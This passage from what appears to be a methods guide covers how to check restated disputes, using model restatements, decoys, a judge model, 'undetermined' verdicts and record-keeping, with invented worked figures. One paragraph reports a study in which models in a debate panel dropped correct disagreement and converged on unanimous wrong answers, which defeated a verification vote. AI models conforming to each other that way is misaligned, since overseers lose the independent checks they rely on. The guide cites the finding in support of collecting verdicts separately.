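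The checker should respond differently when someone accepts a restatement that mispredicts their answers about cases. Suppose Ana accepts her restatement, although it wrongly predicted that she would say the drill maker lied. Neither her acceptance nor the failed prediction should automatically decide the verdict. The checker should show her the conflict and ask what makes the drill maker different. If her explanation adds a condition to the restatement, the revised version has to predict her answers to new cases. If she takes back her answer about the drill maker, the restatement can stand, with both answers on record. If she can't explain the difference, the missing condition remains unresolved.

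| Other conflict | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| The judge passes it, but the party rejects it | Revise it if the party gives a reason that someone can test. Otherwise, mark it unresolved. |
| The party accepts it along with most of the decoys | Give the endorsement almost no weight, and rely on the cases and quotations. |
| The party accepts two restatements that mean different things | Ask about a case that would separate them. |

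These rules work only if the disagreement is still visible, so everyone should record a verdict before seeing anyone else's. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of debate removed almost all disagreement from a panel of models, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. A verification vote that had corrected some mistakes before the debate corrected none afterwards. Most of the change came from models reconsidering their answers and seeing other answers, and the arguments themselves added little. People may be harder to sway, but collecting their answers separately takes little effort.

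### When to return "undetermined"

A dispute can sometimes be diagnosed even when a restatement is unresolved. For example, the checker may not know whether Ana thinks a lie requires the firm to *want* buyers to be wrong. Ben doubts that the firm even knew buyers would be wrong, so on either reading he would dispute her charge and the dispute would be partly verbal. The checker should work out the diagnosis for each reading that is still possible, and return "undetermined" only if the diagnoses differ. Even then, a conditional answer is useful, such as "partly verbal if Ana meant that the firm knew, wholly verbal if she meant only that the figure was wrong".

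The checker should also return "undetermined" if:

- nobody can say what one side meant, and no suitable stand-in is available;
- the parties haven't resolved a conflict between checks that affects the diagnosis;
- the search found no residual dispute, but the ban may have removed the words needed to state one;
- the probability that both restatements are faithful falls below a minimum set in advance.

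For example, the invented rates would meet a minimum of 0.90 if the mistakes were independent (0.94), but not if the judge and the parties shared most of them (0.87). If nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, the verdict should be "undetermined" until there is better evidence.

It helps to say why a result is missing or unclear. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* separates several cases that are easy to adapt:

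| Kind of result | Example with a restatement |
| --- | --- |
| Missing | Ben never replied. |
| Uninterpretable | Ana approved an edited version that still contained "dishonest". |
| Intermediate | Ana said, "More or less." |
| Indeterminate | Ana accepted the decoys as often as the intended restatements, so her answer doesn't change the probability. |

A missing answer calls for another message to Ben, while an indeterminate one calls for a different check.

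Anyone who studies many disputes should keep the undetermined ones in the totals. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that excluding unclear cases can leave only the extremes. If 30 of 100 disputes are wholly verbal and 25 are undetermined, dropping those 25 would raise the share of wholly verbal disputes from 30% to 40%.

### What to record

*PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* requires researchers to describe how they handled uncertain or ambiguous results. A report on a restated dispute should do the same and include enough detail for someone else to challenge the verdict. The entries below are invented, and the probability uses the same 80% starting figure and judge rates as before.

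| Entry | Battery dispute |
| --- | --- |
| Original words | Ana's charge, Ben's denial and their other remarks about lying, with dates |
| Ban list and written standard | Both versions, including any objections from Ana or Ben |
| Restating model | Name, version, full prompt and number of attempts for each party |
| Final restatements | The exact sentences, with each party's edits marked |
| Automatic checks | Ban check passed; the judge's name, its answers and its pass rates on known cases |
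| Test cases | 3 of 4 correct for Ana, 4 of 4 for Ben; Ana excused the drill maker |
| Endorsement | Ana accepted 9 of 10 intended restatements and 4 of 10 decoys; Ben accepted 9 and 2 |
| Probability that both are faithful | 0.85 to 0.93, depending on how many mistakes the judge and the parties share |
| Residual dispute | Did the firm know that its figure would leave buyers with a false belief? |
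| What an answer would settle | "No" would end the argument; "yes" would leave only the word |
| Unresolved | Whether Ana thinks a firm lies if it has no choice about what to print |
| Verdict | Partly verbal |

The record should include rejected restatements and failed checks as well as the final versions. If Ana rejected five restatements before accepting the sixth, readers need to know, because she may have accepted it out of fatigue.
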